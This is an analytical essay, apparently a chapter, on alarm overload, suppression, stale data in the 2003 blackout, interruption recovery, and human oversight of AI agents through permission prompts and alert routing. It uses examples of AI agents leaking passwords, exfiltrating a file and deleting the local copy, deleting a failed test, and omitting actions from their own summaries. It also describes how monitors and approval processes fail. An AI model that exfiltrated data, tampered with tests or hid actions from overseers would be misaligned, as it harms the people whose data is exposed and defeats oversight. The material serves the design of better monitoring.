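Such programmes often begin with the few alarms that sound most often. A badly set limit or faulty sensor can make one alarm switch on and off all day, as the intensive care monitor did for the patient whose heart rate hovered around 130. In Emerson's example, the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the total, and a share above 20% requires action. In a dissertation on alarm floods, Hills found that high-frequency alarms also distort measurements of a plant's performance.

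Repairing these alarms is cheap and greatly reduces benign noise. It helps less with a flood of many different alarms that each sound once or twice.

Priorities help more in an emergency. ABB, a maker of control systems, gives EEMUA's recommended split as 5% high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed this split, about 14 would have been high priority, or one every 48 seconds, which two operators could have handled. This calculation is optimistic, though, because a real emergency will probably set off a larger share of the serious alarms. Engineers also assign priorities in advance and cannot foresee every combination of faults that would make a minor alarm important.

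### What suppression can hide

Suppression removes alarms from the operator's screen by rule. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists several common methods:

- "Eclipsing" hides a high-level alarm once the alarm for an even higher level has sounded.
- Mode-based suppression hides alarms that make no sense in the plant's current state, such as low flow through a pump that staff have switched off.
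- Grouping combines related alarms, and a "first-up" display shows which came first.
- Load shedding automatically drops less important alarms when too many arrive.
- Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a time.

Eclipsing is fairly safe because the second alarm implies the first. Hiding the expected consequences of a fault is riskier, since the same alarm might also have a second cause. How much evidence the operator loses depends on the ratio

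P(alarm | first fault and second fault) / P(alarm | first fault alone).

Suppose a stopped pump sets off a low-flow alarm 95% of the time. Even if a burst pipe further along always sets it off too, the alarm is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely with a burst pipe as with the stopped pump alone. After the pump stops, the alarm is therefore almost no evidence of a burst pipe. If the stopped pump sets off the alarm only 20% of the time, the alarm can be up to five times as likely with a burst pipe, and a rule that hides it whenever the pump stops discards useful evidence.

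An alarm can also be predictable and need its own response. The high level in Milford Haven's flare drum resulted from liquid leaving the overfilled column. A rule that hid every alarm that normally follows the opening of a relief valve might have hidden the most important alarm of the day. A rule should therefore suppress an alarm only if operators could predict it from the alarms still displayed and it requires no separate action.

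Suppression also makes the absence of an alarm harder to interpret. An operator who sees no alarm for a vessel may assume that its level is normal when in fact a rule has hidden the alarm. A nurse could make the same mistake after software mutes a patient's sepsis alerts. Listing the hidden alarms on a separate screen helps only if someone has time to look at it.

### An experiment with filtered alarms

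Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested alarm filtering on a simulated formaldehyde plant in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. One group of 22 received every alarm, while a second group of 23 used a system that filtered out the less critical ones. Two further groups had additional kinds of support.

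In the hardest of three scenarios, cooling failed and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant would supposedly have repaired the fault. An error here meant letting the reactor become dangerously hot. The group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). In this scenario, "response time" measures how long the operator avoided overheating, so a higher number is better, although the paper describes the second result as a slower response.

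The simulator recorded about the same number of alarms in both groups during the flood, so the benefit probably came from what participants saw on the screen rather than from a more stable plant. Filtering made little difference in the two scenarios without a flood, as one would expect if the filter helped by reducing overload.

The evidence for fewer errors is not strong by itself. The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. In one contrary result, the group without filtering set the cooling closer to the value in the written procedure. The researchers had replaced six missing values with zero, which means a perfect setting on this measure and could have affected the comparison.

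The experiment also casts doubt on using alarm acknowledgements to measure awareness. Amazu and colleagues suggest that an operator who acknowledges many alarms may have failed to perceive the critical one. But during the alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms acknowledged and silenced more alarms than the other group and still did better. Because the researchers had planned the fault, the results cannot show what the filter would hide in a fault that nobody had foreseen.

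### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop it safely. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no limit on how many alerts an overseer may receive and no minimum time for reading each one.

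A company could therefore give its overseers a stop button and training about automation bias while sending them an alert every 2.4 seconds. A regulator could reasonably argue that this oversight is ineffective, but would have no numerical limit on alert rates to cite.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because EEMUA 191 is industry guidance and the AI Act is a law that leaves many details to technical standards. A single limit would also make little sense for systems as different as a hiring tool and a power grid. A standard could instead require companies to measure how long an alert takes to judge and then limit the rate accordingly:

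most alerts an hour per overseer = 0.8 × 60 / minutes needed per alert.

The limit is about 59 an hour for alarms that take 49 seconds each to handle, and about five an hour for AI agent transcripts that take ten minutes each to review. At five an hour, agent alerts would already wait a long time in the queue.

Overseers of some relevant systems may get no protection from Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. The amendment's preamble excludes AI intended solely for functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation. A vendor might describe an AI alarm filter as assistance for operators, even though a filter that wrongly hides an alarm can affect safety.

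The amendment also postpones Article 14, partly because the technical standards are late. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. Machinery will instead face equivalent requirements under the machinery regulation, due by the same date.

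Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

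## The 2003 North American blackout: failed alarms and out-of-date data

Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had far more alarms than they could read, the people running a power grid in Ohio on August 14, 2003, had none because their alarm software had stopped working. For about an hour and a half, they took the silence to mean that all was well. During that time, their company, FirstEnergy, lost three of its major transmission lines. The failures then spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. U.S. losses were between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

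Four organisations were watching parts of this grid. FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, whose job was to watch a wider region and warn the companies in it. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, owned one end of an important line, and PJM was AEP's coordinator.

### The afternoon of August 14

A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it automatically. Three FirstEnergy lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

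| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's model of the grid stops giving usable results |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio trips | MISO's model still counts the line as connected |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton trips and reconnects | AEP calls FirstEnergy about it at 14:32 |
| 14:54 | | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
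| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:08 | | FirstEnergy's computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper trips | MISO detects an overload and calls FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are failing | A FirstEnergy operator reports the computer problem to the computer staff |
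| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips | Operators can no longer prevent the blackout |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units are down | |

### A silent failure

The alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly correct readings, so an operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have found the lost lines by checking the screens one at a time. The Register (2004) calls this a "silent failure" because the operators had no warning that the alarms had failed.

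The system automatically paged the computer staff when each server failed, but they did not tell the operators. When the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, the diagnostics showed every expected program running. The alarm program was running but still stuck, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

The operators could in principle have worked it out from the silence. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical analysis by the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, estimates that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in those 90 minutes. Such alarms are benign noise, but they do show that the alarm system works. If they arrive at random at an average rate r, then

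chance of no alarm in t minutes = e^(−rt).

With 40 routine alarms in 90 minutes, the alarm rate r is about 0.44 a minute. At that rate, a working system has about a 1.2% chance of staying silent for a given ten minutes, and about a 1 in 7,000 chance for a given twenty. Real alarms cluster, so long gaps are more common than this, but an hour of silence should still have looked very odd.

People easily miss that something routine has stopped, and the operators were busy with low voltages. They still had reason to distrust the system, because its alarms had failed before. One desk's log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

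Reducing benign noise makes this kind of failure harder to notice. At a plant that meets the target of one alarm per ten minutes, there is a 37% chance of hearing no alarm for ten minutes when everything is working. That chance falls to 1% only after about 46 minutes of silence. A company that cuts its routine alarms therefore needs some other sign that the system is working.

### Why the callers were not believed

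AEP's first call concerned a line that had already reconnected, so if the FirstEnergy operator had checked the screens, they would have shown it in service. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip from its own equipment. The FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's failed alarm system had apparently led AEP, whose alarms worked, to doubt a correct reading.

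The operator's reasoning would have been sound if the alarms had been working. But silence from an alarm system, like an empty log search, is weaker evidence that nothing has happened if the system may have failed. If a working system reports 99% of trips, silence is about 100 times as likely when no trip has occurred as when one has. A 10% chance that the system has failed reduces that ratio to about nine. A fairly small doubt about the alarms should therefore have led the operator to give the caller's report much more weight. The conflict between the report and the silent alarms was also evidence that the alarms had failed, and each further call strengthened that evidence.

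The later calls were harder to interpret. From 15:35, staff at the Mansfield power plant, the Perry nuclear plant and a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania reported disturbances but could not say which line had caused them. One FirstEnergy operator decided that it must be "somebody else's problem". At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault, but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, so the report looked false. At 15:56, when PJM called about an overload, FirstEnergy's staff still thought that AEP must have lost something.

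The operators also rarely told each other what they had heard. One worked across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the control room had no wall map showing which lines were out. The task force considers this lack of sharing the most important reason they took so long to put the clues together. NERC argues that better communication inside the control room would not have prevented the blackout. Both may be right, since most of the calls came after 15:32, leaving little time to act even if the operators had shared them.

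### The regional coordinator's incorrect model

MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. It had a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of which lines are connected and calculates the flows and voltages across the grid. A second program then automates projection, the third level of situation awareness in Endsley's model, by testing what would happen if another line or power plant failed.

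The model became inaccurate at 12:15 because it still showed a disconnected line as connected. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the setting that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the model by about 13:00 but went to lunch without switching the setting back on. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped and the model was wrong again. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. They did not check with PJM for another 20 minutes. The programs produced good results at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line.

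MISO had another tool that monitored selected groups of lines. Its list of outages came from a shared database that companies did not have to update promptly, and some updated it once a day. The tool therefore still listed the Harding–Chamberlin line as connected after it had tripped. NERC found that, with current information, the tool could have predicted at 15:10 that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line. MISO called FirstEnergy about this danger at 15:36, not knowing that Hanna–Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier.

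Signals from Harding–Chamberlin's circuit breakers, the large switches that disconnect a line, reached MISO on time. But the alarm identified only the breaker, so an operator had to look up which line it belonged to. MISO's operators missed the alarm and did not learn of the outage until that evening.

Operators might also have missed a timely warning about FirstEnergy among hundreds of others. The task force says MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, although elsewhere it describes the same tool as effectively out of service at that time.

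### What each organisation missed

The task force does not use Endsley's levels, so the classification below is an interpretation of its account.

| Who | Level that failed first | What they missed | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's operators | Perception | The alarms had stopped | 88 minutes, from 14:14 |
| FirstEnergy's operators | Perception | Major lines were tripping | About 40 minutes, from 15:05 |
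| FirstEnergy's computer staff | Comprehension | The server failures left operators without alarms | 48 minutes, from 14:54 |
| MISO | Perception | Harding–Chamberlin had tripped | From 15:05 until the evening |
| MISO | Projection | One more loss would cause an overload | 36 minutes, from 15:05 |
| AEP and PJM | Comprehension | The overload they saw followed the loss of Hanna–Juniper | Up to 9 minutes, from 15:32 |

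FirstEnergy's operators knew by about 15:45 that they were in trouble, which left them about 20 minutes to act. They never declared an emergency or deliberately cut off some customers, the one measure likely to work. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. A smaller cut would have been enough before 15:41.

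But twenty minutes may not have been long enough to cut demand. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing so and could disconnect few customers remotely, so staff would have had to travel to switches. Its operators also had no simulator training for emergencies. Working alarms would have given them three times as long to respond, but would not have guaranteed a good response.

### How an old reading passes for a new one

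Pen-and-paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room recorded the load on certain transmission lines. When both servers were down, the paper kept moving, but the pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line. The screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The investigators found no sign that any operator reported the frozen charts, although someone mentioned "flatlining" in a telephone call at 15:01. The Harding–Chamberlin transmission line tripped four minutes later, while the servers were still down.

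A frozen chart looks the same as a chart of something steady. The error in an old reading is roughly

error = age of the reading × how fast the quantity is changing.

On a calm day almost nothing changes, so even a reading several minutes old is nearly right, and operators learn to rely on it. During an emergency, the same delay can hide the whole problem. When Hanna–Juniper tripped, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%, so a reading one minute old would have shown a comfortable margin on an overloaded line.

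If the display doesn't show how old its readings are, the operator has no cue to stop relying on them. A timestamp beside each value would help, and greying out any value past a set age would probably help more, because a busy person won't keep comparing timestamps with the clock. AI investigators that dismiss alerts when records are missing make a related mistake, since they too treat a lack of new data as a sign that nothing is wrong.

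Labeling the age of a calculated result takes more care than labeling the age of a measurement, because a new result can depend on old inputs. MISO's monitoring tool could have displayed the current time beside a result that depended on the previous day's list of outages. The display should therefore show the age of the oldest input that could change the result.

### How delays add up

Late data does the most harm when other delays follow it. Suppose an AI agent leaks a password at 10:00 and a thief will use it at 12:30. The alert reaches the queue after a delay in the data. A reviewer then has to reach and read it, responders investigate for 30 minutes, and changing the password takes another ten. The company has time to spare only if

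data latency + queue and review + investigation + action < time until the harm.

With a data latency of 30 minutes, the reviewer must finish within 80 minutes of the alert's arrival. The table shows the chance that the company changes the password in time if the reviewer clears six alerts an hour on average, as in the earlier example.

| Data latency | Five alerts an hour | 5.7 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
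| None | 84% | 42% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 57% | 22% |

For the busier reviewer, eliminating a 30-minute latency raises the chance of success from 33% to 42%, but cutting the queue to five alerts an hour raises it to 74%. Faster logs may achieve little if the alerts then wait for hours. Delays are also easy to overlook when different teams own them, because each team can meet its own target while the total is too long. OpenAI's responders, for example, connected the alert of July 19, 2026 to the right test, but only after agents had read hundreds of passwords.

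In Ohio, the Sammis–Star line tripped about 60 minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line. For 40 of those minutes, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that any line was out. AEP responded faster, asking PJM at 15:35 to arrange cuts in the power that companies were sending across the region. Such cuts usually take effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, which here meant 16:05 at the earliest. The line AEP wanted to protect tripped at 15:41, and the task force found that the cuts would have done little for it anyway.

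### Checking that the alarms still work

FirstEnergy applied fixes from General Electric, which had supplied the alarm system, and sped up its plans to replace the system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. Fixing the bug prevents one kind of stall, but the next failure may have a different cause. NERC refuses to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause of the blackout. It blames decisions by people and organisations, including FirstEnergy's failure to install anything that would detect when the alarm system stopped working.

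A later rule, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm processor fails. This corrects one of FirstEnergy's mistakes, sending automatic pages only to the computer staff. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical design, the alarm program sends a regular signal, and separate software raises an alert if the signal stops. According to the rationale, a stalled alarm processor must not also bring down its monitor.

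A good version of this check sends a dummy reading that should set off an alarm and confirms that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. Run every five minutes, it would have exposed the failure at FirstEnergy by about 14:19, 46 minutes before the first major line tripped. Checking only that the alarm program was running would have missed the failure, because FirstEnergy's diagnostics correctly found that it was running. To avoid adding noise, the software can confirm the dummy alarm itself and notify the operators only when it doesn't arrive. A company could test a monitor of AI agents in the same way, by giving it a transcript that it should flag.

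The industry was slow to adopt such measures. When a blackout struck Arizona, southern California and part of Mexico in 2011, grid companies had still not made the 2003 recommendations on real-time operation part of routine practice, according to *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability* (2013). In its case for the new rule, *Project 2009-02 SAR Justification* (2015), NERC acknowledged that a gap in real-time situational awareness had persisted even as other reliability standards improved.

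The rules are less specific about stale data. NERC requires companies to describe how they will show staff the quality of the analysis results they rely on, but leaves the design of the display to each company. A 2021 review by federal regulators and the industry's reliability bodies examined how control centres manage the loss of real-time data. According to a summary by ReliabilityFirst (2023), a regional reliability organisation, the review recommended workable backup plans, with training in how to use them, and ways to maintain situational awareness when the usual tools fail. FirstEnergy's operators would have needed both, but could not have used either without knowing that their tools had failed.

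## Interruptions: simulated command rooms and people supervising AI agents

FirstEnergy's operators could not see changes because the charts they were watching had frozen. Operators can also miss changes on a working display when an interruption draws their attention away, as each telephone call did at FirstEnergy that afternoon.

### What people miss while they are away

People usually notice a change on a screen because the movement draws their eye. If the change happens while they are looking elsewhere, they have to compare the screen with their memory of it, and they are surprisingly bad at this. Psychologists call this failure change blindness.

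In the password example, suppose a colleague asks the reviewer a question just after she reads the alert. In the two minutes she takes to answer, the agent creates the compressed file, sends it out of the company and deletes its own copy. When she looks back, the list of files is the same as before. She could still find the transfer in the log, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to look.

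*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) measured this effect with 35 people who watched a simulated airspace around a warship. About 50 aircraft were on the screen at any time, and each 15-minute session had about 36 changes to report, such as an unknown aircraft turning towards the ship. Five times a session, the screen went blank without warning for 30 seconds or two minutes while participants rated their workload. Between a third and a half of the changes happened during these gaps.

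The researchers counted only the time when a change was visible on the screen. Participants with no extra help took 17 seconds on average to report a change that happened in front of them, and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption. They also missed many changes. Changes that left a trace were easier to report. For example, an aircraft just inside one of the distance rings around the ship had probably just crossed it. But the map did not show altitude, so participants could spot a sudden descent only by selecting the aircraft and remembering its earlier altitude.

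An interruption also slows people down even when they have missed nothing important. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) gave 62 students a harder task on a similar radar screen. The students had to classify each aircraft by threat, judge how soon the hostile ones would reach the ship, and shoot them down. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds and the students answered three questions about the mission. No aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it, so the experiment could not measure missed attacks.

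Measuring only the time to the first action, or only how mentally demanding students found the task, would have underestimated the harm from these interruptions. Students without any aid made their first click 2.1 seconds after the radar returned, but they made decisions more slowly for about the next 20 seconds, and Hodgetts and colleagues estimate that full recovery can take up to a minute. Students also defended the ship less well in the interrupted scenarios, although they did not rate those scenarios as more mentally demanding.

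*Background sound impairs interruption recovery in dynamic task situations* (Hodgetts, Vachon and Tremblay, 2014) describes an earlier radar experiment in which people slowed down more, and for longer, after an interruption when there was background sound.

Researchers disagree about how people resume an interrupted task. In one theory, they retrieve the suspended goal with help from cues on the screen. This fits tasks that don't change during the interruption, such as programming a video recorder. On a radar screen the cues have moved, so people may have to build a new picture of the situation instead. The eye-tracking results in the 2015 study favour the second view. Students without an aid looked back to the same part of the screen only 49% of the time, less often than students with either of the two aids, yet they recovered fastest. They also moved their eyes between parts of the screen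 more often, as if surveying the whole scene again. However, the aids changed the screen's layout, so memory was not the only difference between the groups.

### Displays that list what changed

An obvious remedy is to show people what they missed. St. John and colleagues compared several ways to do this. One group could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, so that a two-minute gap took six seconds. Another saw a red triangle on each aircraft that had changed. A third had a table listing the time of each change, the aircraft and a short description.

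The table worked best by far. Participants who used it missed no changes and reported them 57% faster than people with no aid. The triangles also prevented most misses, but they didn't show what had changed, and participants made many wrong guesses. Replay was worse than no aid on one measure of speed, because people spent time watching it and still failed to spot the changes. They still used it about 30 times a session from beginning to end.

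However, the test favored the table. Participants only had to report significant changes, and the table listed every one, with no false entries, so they could complete the task by copying it. The result shows that a correct list is quicker to use than a map, but not that it helped people understand the situation better.

Later experiments with a similar table gave mixed results. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested one without interruptions in two experiments. In one experiment participants only had to spot changes, and in the other they also had to defend the ship. The following table compares these two experiments with the two that included interruptions.

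| Participants | Tasks | Interruptions | Effect of the change table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 people (five groups) | Spotting changes | 30 seconds and two minutes | No changes missed; reports 57% faster |
| 39 students | Spotting changes | None | Fewer changes missed; faster reports; lower mental load |
| 51 students | Spotting changes and defending the ship | None | 14.9% of critical changes missed instead of 13.2%, which may be chance; more hits on the ship; higher mental load |
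| 62 students (three groups) | Classifying aircraft and defending the ship | 24 seconds | First action after 2.6 seconds instead of 2.1; higher mental load |

The table therefore helped only people who had nothing else to do. The busy students in the 2016 study looked at it only about 2% of the time. Even so, it seems to have hindered them, because they were more likely than students without the table to look directly at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still not respond. Vallières and colleagues think the table used up attention that the students needed to make sense of what they saw. Some students may also have noticed a change but been too busy to act, since the researchers counted a change as missed if a student didn't act on it within 15 seconds.

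The table's design may also have mattered. The version used in 2005 listed only significant changes and made a sound for each one. The later version silently listed every change, and only eight of the 33 changes in each scenario were critical. But it still helped when spotting changes was the only task, so clutter can't be the whole explanation.

The third group in the 2015 study had a timeline that showed when each aircraft would reach the ship. These students took 3.0 seconds to resume and defended the ship significantly less well than those with no aid. Their defence suffered about as much without an interruption as with one, so the timeline seems to have burdened them throughout the task. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest filtering such displays and putting the most important items first. They also suggest hiding the aid just after an interruption and bringing it back gradually, but doing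 this with a list of changes would remove it when people most need it.

Alerts can also use touch instead of sight. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated self-driving cars and drones. A vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from raised their awareness without adding to their workload. This evidence is weak because participants rated their own awareness and nobody interrupted them.

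### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator can also lose track of events while at her station if a machine does the work and she only watches. She makes fewer decisions, has less reason to check the details and gradually stops following them. When the machine fails, she has to work out what is happening before she can take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle.

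A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this trade-off across earlier experiments. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but people had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. AI agents choose and carry out long series of actions by themselves, which is well beyond that point.

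The real command rooms that these experiments imitated are now acquiring such agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe an American programme, launched in June 2026, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They also argue that when agents delegate work to other agents, the operator understands less and has less time to intervene. They did not measure these effects, because their review did not cover the methods needed to test how well people supervise. An experiment like the one with the 62 students could help to measure them if participants supervised agents that sometimes failed during an interruption.

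### Permission prompts

Many coding agents stop and ask the user for approval before taking certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. The user has usually been doing something else, so each request interrupts her work after a period when she wasn't watching the agent.

Prompts are poorly timed because users typically answer them in the first 20 seconds after returning to a task, when people in the radar experiments were slowest. The radar operators came back to a full picture of the airspace, but a prompt may show only a single command, which can look harmless without the steps that led to it. For example, a request to upload a compressed file may not show whether the file contains test results or passwords.

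Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point out that users have to do their own work while judging whether each step is safe. Similarly, the students had to defend the ship as well as notice changes.

A high approval rate might seem to prove that users have stopped paying attention, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. If a share b of requests is harmful, and the user refuses a share h of the harmful requests and a share r of the harmless ones, then

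approval rate = 1 − bh − (1 − b)r.

If 1% of requests are harmful and users refuse 2% of harmless ones, a user who catches every harmful request approves about 97% of all requests, and a user who catches none approves about 98%. Ordinary differences in how often people refuse harmless requests would hide a gap that small. To find out whether users are paying attention, a company would have to plant some harmful requests, with the actions disabled, and count how many of them users refuse.

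Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

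Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are probably right in most cases. But a user who relies on the plan judges the agent's actions only once, at the start, and will not notice if it later departs from the plan. Tests cover only what their author thought of. In the password example, the agent could follow its plan, pass every test and still send the file. It could also tamper with the tests, as an agent in Zhang's study did when it deleted a test it had failed to convert.

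Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI gradually damages the skills that oversight requires. That could well happen, since people who stop writing code are likely to get worse at reading it. But the evidence for agents is still early, and some of it is developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train later models on people's responses. A user who approves a harmful action without reading it would then teach the model that the action was acceptable.

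The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help users regain their awareness, and rotating staff before their attention fades. Adding pauses everywhere would worsen approval fatigue, so designers have to choose them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a week, two of them harmful. If the company lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and requires approval only for access to anything outside it, the requests might fall to 20, including both harmful ones. One request in ten would then be harmful instead of one in 100, so the user would have much more reason to read each one.

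However, she would look at the agent's work a tenth as often and would have more to catch up on each time. A short list of important changes since her last look, such as the agent opening a password file and creating an archive, would help. The radar experiments suggest keeping the list very short for someone with other work to do. Separate software should compile it from the log, because an agent hiding something could leave it out of its own summary.

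### Routing alerts by the operator's load

If busy people handle interruptions badly, software could hold back minor alerts until they have time. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarines, where a technician with demanding combat duties would also watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many alerts come from harmless misconfigurations, some of which the crew can't fix at sea.

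The proposal depends on the technician's mental load, which Conklin and colleagues would infer from data the vessel already records. Under their rules, load counts as high if, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. Earlier researchers used brain or heart sensors, which can estimate load with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory but are impractical on a submarine.

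The software would combine this estimate with a risk score for each alert and choose one of four responses:

- It handles the alert itself and keeps a record.
- It shows the technician only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
- It asks the technician to review all of the reasoning.
- It sends the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

An alert needs a higher risk score to reach the technician when load rises, and a lower one when the submarine has an active outside connection through which an attack could arrive. The technician would therefore see more alerts during a routine communications period, and fewer while the crew was evading a torpedo and the submarine had no outside connection.

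Nobody has tested the system. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that the vessel's data can predict when people review alerts badly, as a hypothesis. They also say the rules need calibration against recorded data and human performance.

The estimate may not work well. It applies to the whole room, so it would be the same for a new technician and an experienced one. It would not account for a distracting conversation or a badly designed display. The students in the radar experiment defended the ship less well after an interruption, but they did not feel a heavier load, so even a perfect measure of load would miss some moments when people are vulnerable.

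As with a nurse deciding whether to check an alarm, deciding which alerts should wait depends on how much harm a response could prevent, as well as on the technician's workload. Suppose that on a quiet watch an interruption does 1 unit of harm and a response to a true alert prevents 200 units. The technician should see any alert with more than a 0.5% (1 in 200) chance of being true. If an interruption does five times as much harm during a busy period, the threshold rises to 2.5%. But Conklin and colleagues note that the busiest periods are often when an intrusion would do the most damage. If an intrusion would also do five times as much harm, the threshold returns to 0.5%, and the software should hold back no more alerts than on a quiet watch. If the overloaded technician would respond correctly to only half of the true alerts, the threshold should be 1%. The proposal adjusts for the chance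 of an attack, but its rules include no separate estimate of how much worse an attack would be at that moment.

An attacker might also exploit the load estimate. The proposal excludes some signals from the estimate because an attacker could influence them, but elsewhere it includes the volume of alerts. If many minor alerts raised the estimated load, an intruder could trigger them to make the software hold back the alert about the real intrusion.

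The paper acknowledges that people may come to approve whatever the software decides, much as Microsoft's analysts often accepted a wrong verdict that an email was harmless. It therefore requires the software to save for later audit every alert it handles alone, and to send some of those alerts to the technician anyway. The technician would also need a way to catch up when he returns to the cyber display after a busy period, as he would after a long interruption.

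In a fairly simple first test, researchers could plant known attacks among the alerts in a simulator, vary how busy the crew is, and check whether the vessel's data predicts which attacks the technician misses. If it does, they could compare load-based routing with routing by risk alone. They would have to count both the attacks the technician saw and misjudged and those the software held back, which the productivity measure in Microsoft's phishing trial left out.
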